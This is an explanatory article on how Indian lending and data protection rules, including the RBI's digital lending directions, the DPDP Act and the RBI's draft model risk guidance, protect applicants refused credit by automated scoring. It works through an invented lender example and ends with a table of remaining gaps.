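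A refused applicant cannot check whether the lender's explanation is true, so a regulator has to be able to inspect the model. The Srikrishna committee relied on research led by Raghavan in this area, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's profile. *Effective Enforcement of a Data Protection Regime*, a 2018 Dvara working paper, proposed combining risk-based supervision with responsive regulation.

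No regulator can inspect every company, so under risk-based supervision regulators look first where misuse would do the most damage. The committee's bill similarly let the regulator place heavier duties on certain companies according to how much data they processed, how sensitive the data was, their turnover, their use of new technology and the risk of harm. A large lender that scored people from phone data could well have been given these duties.

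Responsive regulation means matching the penalty to the company's behaviour. Another Asia Times article argued for this approach in India and described a pyramid of sanctions, in which the regulator begins with mild measures and moves to harsher ones if the company does not cooperate. The sanction at the top must be severe enough to deter the worst offenders.

Under this approach, the regulator might first ask the invented lender to compare approvals and repayment for women and men. If the lender refused, the regulator could order an independent audit, then fine it, and finally stop it from using the model. A lender that had made an honest mistake could correct it early at little cost. But the lender would keep wrongly refusing applicants while the regulator went through these steps, so applicants would also need a quick way to have their cases reviewed.

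The approach depends on a regulator willing to use its strongest powers, including against politically influential companies. Dvara's concern about the independence of the Data Protection Authority therefore matters to borrowers too. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, also objected that the 2019 bill reduced the authority's powers relative to the central government's.

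Dvara got little of what it wanted from the parliamentary committee, which reported in December 2021. PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* shows that the committee recommended a timetable for bringing the law into force, but also wanted the law to cover non-personal data. According to The Quint's *Why Is the JPC Report on the Personal Data Protection Bill Being Criticised?*, the committee added no safeguards against the government's exemptions and weakened the regulator further. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. The DPDP Act, which parliament passed a year later, gives people no direct right to compensation, as ELP's *The DPDPAs Enforcement Gap* (2026) points out.

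## Indian lending and data protection rules as of 2026

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a non-bank lender's app refuses the applicant with 50 contacts. The applicant can complain to the lender and then to the RBI's ombudsman. From May 2027 they can also use the DPDP Act to find out what data the lender holds and have errors corrected. Neither the RBI's digital lending rules nor the Act gives them a right to know why the lender refused.

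### What the app may collect

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) set up a working group on digital lending in January 2021, after it and the police received complaints about the conduct of fringe app lenders, according to the RBI's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending*. The RBI issued guidelines in September 2022, then repealed them in May 2025 and issued fuller directions, according to an article on Mondaq. In November 2025 it included its digital lending rules for non-bank lenders in a wider set of binding directions (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), which it updated in April 2026.

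Under these directions, lending apps may not read a phone's contact list, call logs, files or media. They may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up and identify a customer who explicitly agrees. The lender in the invented example would therefore have to drop the number of contacts from its formula. The list of forbidden items ends in "etc.", so it is unclear whether the ban covers text messages or the names of installed apps, which helped to predict default at CASHe.

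A lender also can't assess someone on phone data alone. Before making any loan, it must obtain at least the applicant's age, occupation and income and keep them on record for audit.

The app may collect other data only if the lender needs it and the applicant has explicitly agreed. Applicants can refuse consent for particular data, limit sharing with third parties, withdraw their consent and have the data deleted. Formally, this is better than the all-or-nothing choice that Raghavan and Singh described. But the digital lending chapter does not require a lender to continue with an application if the person withholds data, so someone who badly needs a loan may have little more choice than before.

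### Complaining about the refusal

The lender has to name a complaints officer on its website and in its app. A borrower or applicant can go to the RBI's ombudsman if the lender rejects the complaint, gives an unsatisfactory answer or does not reply within 30 days. They do not need to find out which company produced the score, because the lender remains liable for the firms that help it assess borrowers.

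The directions do not define "borrower", so a lender could argue that an applicant it refused was never a borrower. The better reading includes applicants, because the same chapter uses the word for people whose creditworthiness the lender has not yet assessed.

Applicants may find it harder to know what to complain about. If the app read the contact list, the applicant has a clear breach to report, and the phone's permission settings may help prove it. If the lender used bank records with consent, the applicant may suspect an error without knowing which figure to challenge. The chapter does not require lenders to explain a refusal, have a person review it or keep the scoring model open to audit. Lenders must send customers the loan documents and privacy policies when they take out a loan, but a refused applicant never reaches that stage. The RBI's separate directions on responsible business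 conduct also bind these lenders.

An applicant who asks the lender to delete their data before complaining may lose the only evidence of what went wrong.

Apps that offer loans from several lenders must also name the lenders that did not match the applicant's request, treat similarly placed borrowers consistently and document their matching method. This is the closest the chapter comes to a rule on fairness, but it does not cover each lender's own scoring. A consistent method could still favour men if it applied the same misleading proxy to everyone.

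### Enforcement and the Delhi High Court case

Each lender's compliance officer must certify that the lender's apps follow the data rules. The RBI publishes a list of the apps that lenders report, but does not check the information in it.

A public interest petition in the Delhi High Court alleges that some lenders ignore the rules and that their apps still read contacts and call logs, according to Outlook Money. On 7 January 2026 the court issued notice to the central government and the RBI, and said the petition raised "a serious concern" (Delhi High Court, 2026). *Delhi High Court Seeks RBI’s Response on PIL Alleging Data Breach* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that the judges also told the RBI to put its enforcement of the 2025 directions on record. "We are concerned with what action you are taking," they said, according to NewsDrum's *Delhi HC seeks RBI stand on PIL over data protection violation*.

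The court did not find in its order that any lender broke the rules. But a full answer from the RBI would help show whether the ban on reading contacts works in practice.

### Why the general law took so long

The government withdrew the Personal Data Protection Bill in August 2022. The responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the parliamentary committee had recommended 81 amendments to the 99-section bill, and he promised a new one (quoted in JURIST, *Indian government withdraws data protection bill from parliament*, 2022).

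In *Are we there yet?*, an article for her think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum, Raghavan looked for other reasons. The article cites commentators who said the government could have worked many of the changes into the existing bill. Global companies and the US government had objected to limits on sending data abroad, and India was in a wider dispute with large American technology companies. Six members of the parliamentary committee had dissented over the exemptions for government agencies. The bill had also come to cover matters outside data protection, such as non-personal data and rules for hardware makers.

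The article does not discuss lending. The main future risk it described was that officials, who increasingly saw personal data as a national asset for growth, could become less willing to protect privacy.

Carnegie India (2022) considered the withdrawal pragmatic and thought it reflected a desire to rethink the law's scope. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought the earlier versions were poor but that parliament could have built on them. The delay hurt borrowers. The Srikrishna committee published its draft in 2018, and people will not be able to use the rights in the law that replaced it until 2027.

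The DPDP Act needed detailed rules before it could work. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) are dated 13 November 2025. India Code's official text, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), sets out three phases.

| Start date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions and the legal basis for the Data Protection Board |
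| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Duties of data fiduciaries, people's rights, complaints and penalties |

The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas puts each date a day later, in line with the rules' publication on 14 November.

Consent managers are companies that will let people give, track and withdraw consent in one place. They resemble account aggregators but are not limited to financial data. Rijo (2026) reports in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that companies can now apply to become one. A consent manager could help the refused applicant see which firms have permission to use their data, but could not tell them how the lender calculated the score.

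### What the applicant can demand from May 2027

The applicant will be able to ask the lender for a summary of their personal data and how it is used, and for the names of the firms that received it. In the invented example, the lender might answer that it used recharge records and the number of contacts to assess creditworthiness. The applicant could then check the two figures but would not learn that 70 contacts would have been enough.

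The Act allows the government to add to what companies must disclose on request. A future rule might therefore require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, with no need for a new act of parliament.

The lender must correct inaccurate or misleading data and fill in anything missing. It must also ensure that data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them for a decision that affects the person. This duty could help the applicant who has just bought a new phone, since they could argue that a nearly empty contact list is incomplete. As under the 2019 bill, correction would not help someone whose data are accurate.

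The Act gives no right to refuse an automated decision, have a person review it or receive an explanation. The word "automated" appears only in its definitions. The Act also omits the general duty to process data fairly, which Dvara had wanted to strengthen, and allows companies to process data for any purpose that the law does not expressly forbid.

The limits on consent are stronger. Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a patient agrees to share their contact list with a telemedicine app, but the consent does not cover the list because the app does not need it. A lender would probably argue that it needs any data that predict default. The Board or a court would then have to decide whether "necessary" means useful for the lender's model or something stricter.

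The Act is closer to Dvara's position on harm. People can complain about a breach of their rights without showing that it harmed them, and a company must report every data breach to the people affected. The Act's official statement of objects doesn't credit Dvara or any other outside group, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Dvara influenced the Act.

An applicant has to complain to the lender before going to the Data Protection Board. Companies will have up to 90 days to answer requests, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. If the refused applicant writes on 13 May 2027, the lender could take until 11 August to answer, more than eight months after the refusal. By then the applicant might have found the money elsewhere or gone without it.

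The Board can order a company to comply and can fine it up to ₹500 million for breaches such as ignoring a correction request, but only if the breach is significant. The fine goes to the government, and the applicant gets no compensation. A person who files a false or frivolous complaint can be fined up to ₹10,000, which could discourage someone who suspects a mistake but can't prove it.

Suing the lender may not help either, since the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Board has power to decide. In May 2027 the Act will also remove section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which requires companies to compensate people for losses caused by negligent protection of sensitive data, such as losses from a leak. That section never covered ordinary loan refusals.

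The government can exempt startups and other companies, which may include some lenders, from the Act's requirements to give notice, ensure accuracy and answer requests for access. Many scoring firms are young, so this exemption could matter a great deal in lending if the government uses it widely.

The Board also has no chairperson or members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Complaints begin in May 2027, and a board appointed just before then would have little time to build up the technical staff it needs to examine a scoring model.

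### The RBI's draft guidance on models

The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) deals more directly with scoring models, but it is a draft. It would apply to the models that banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies build or buy. The RBI released it on 24 June and took comments until 24 July, according to its notice *RBI invites public comments* (2026).

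The draft follows a narrower 2024 draft from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, and an advisory report from August 2025 by the RBI's committee on responsible and ethical AI, known as FREE-AI. The final guidance would replace a chapter on credit risk models that the RBI wrote in 2002, long before Indian lenders began to score people using data from their phones.

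Under the draft, lenders should not use any model that harms consumers, and their complaints procedures should cover the models that customers deal with. Lenders should test for unfair treatment of customer groups and have people independent of the developers check each model. Contracts with scoring firms should give the lender and its regulator the right to audit the model. Lenders should keep records of old models for at least ten years, which would help anyone investigating a complaint after the lender had changed its model.

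A fairness test could catch the gap in approvals between men and women in the invented example. But the draft does not define fairness or set an acceptable gap, so each lender would choose its own test. It also does not define harm to consumers, who can be hurt both by a wrongful refusal and by a loan they cannot repay.

Under the RBI's draft guidance, lenders should set standards for how well they can explain the main factors behind a model's results, with higher standards for models that significantly affect customers. The Data Security Council of India's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) treats explainability as a hard requirement. That seems too strong, because a lender could still use a model it can't fully explain if it added more testing and monitoring.

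The draft also would not entitle a refused applicant to the explanation. This is strange, because a lender that can already identify the main factors behind a refusal for its own staff could share those factors with the applicant at little extra cost. Under the draft, the lender's staff should be able to override the model and should review its decisions from time to time, but the applicant could not demand such a review.

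Under the DPDP Act, companies that the government designates as "significant" because of the amount or sensitivity of their data will have to assess risks to people's rights and undergo an audit every year, according to SGCMS's guide, *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDPA) Rules, 2025*. They must also check their algorithmic software, which the guide describes as software for hosting, storing, updating and sharing data. A lender might argue that this doesn't cover its scoring model.

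### How strict the rules should be

The RBI's 2021 working group preferred principles to detailed rules because lenders can apply principles to new products, while very prescriptive rules might stifle innovation. It also wanted the same standards for the same kind of lending, whatever the technology. Lenders can cite the call-record study, in which approvals fell after a lender lost a source of data, as a warning about strict limits.

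However, the working group did not want to leave lenders to regulate themselves. It thought India needed firmer limits on recurring problems, and the later ban on reading contact lists is one such limit. Refusing loans without giving reasons may be another recurring problem, and critics such as the LiveLaw article's author want borrowers to have a right to an explanation and to human review.

The critics have the stronger case on explanations, since lenders could give reasons for their decisions without losing access to any data. Flexible principles also suit lenders better than borrowers. A lender can hire lawyers and statisticians to work out what "fairness" requires of its model, but an applicant needs a specific right and a deadline. The RBI's 30-day limit for resolving complaints is useful for that reason. Lenders have a stronger argument for flexibility in how models are designed and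 tested, since a rule written for a simple formula might make little sense for a model with 10,000 inputs.

The table compares the main safeguards proposed for borrowers with the digital lending rules for non-bank lenders, the DPDP Act and the RBI's draft guidance.

| Safeguard | In force in December 2026 | Starting in May 2027 or in draft | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | No duty in the digital lending rules | Act: summary of data and their use. Draft: models that lenders can explain | No right to the reasons for a refusal in the Act or the draft |
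| Redress | Complaint to the lender, then the RBI's ombudsman | Act: correction of data and complaints to the Board | No right to human review or compensation in the Act |
| Fairness | Consistent matching by apps with several lenders | Draft: tests for unfair treatment of groups | No general duty of fairness in the Act, and no set test in the draft |
| Data limits | No access to contacts, call logs or files; explicit consent for other data | Act: consent covers only necessary data | Unclear how much data a lender "needs" |
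| Supervision | Lenders certify their own apps | Act: audits of significant companies. Draft: independent checks and audit rights | Board without members; draft not binding |
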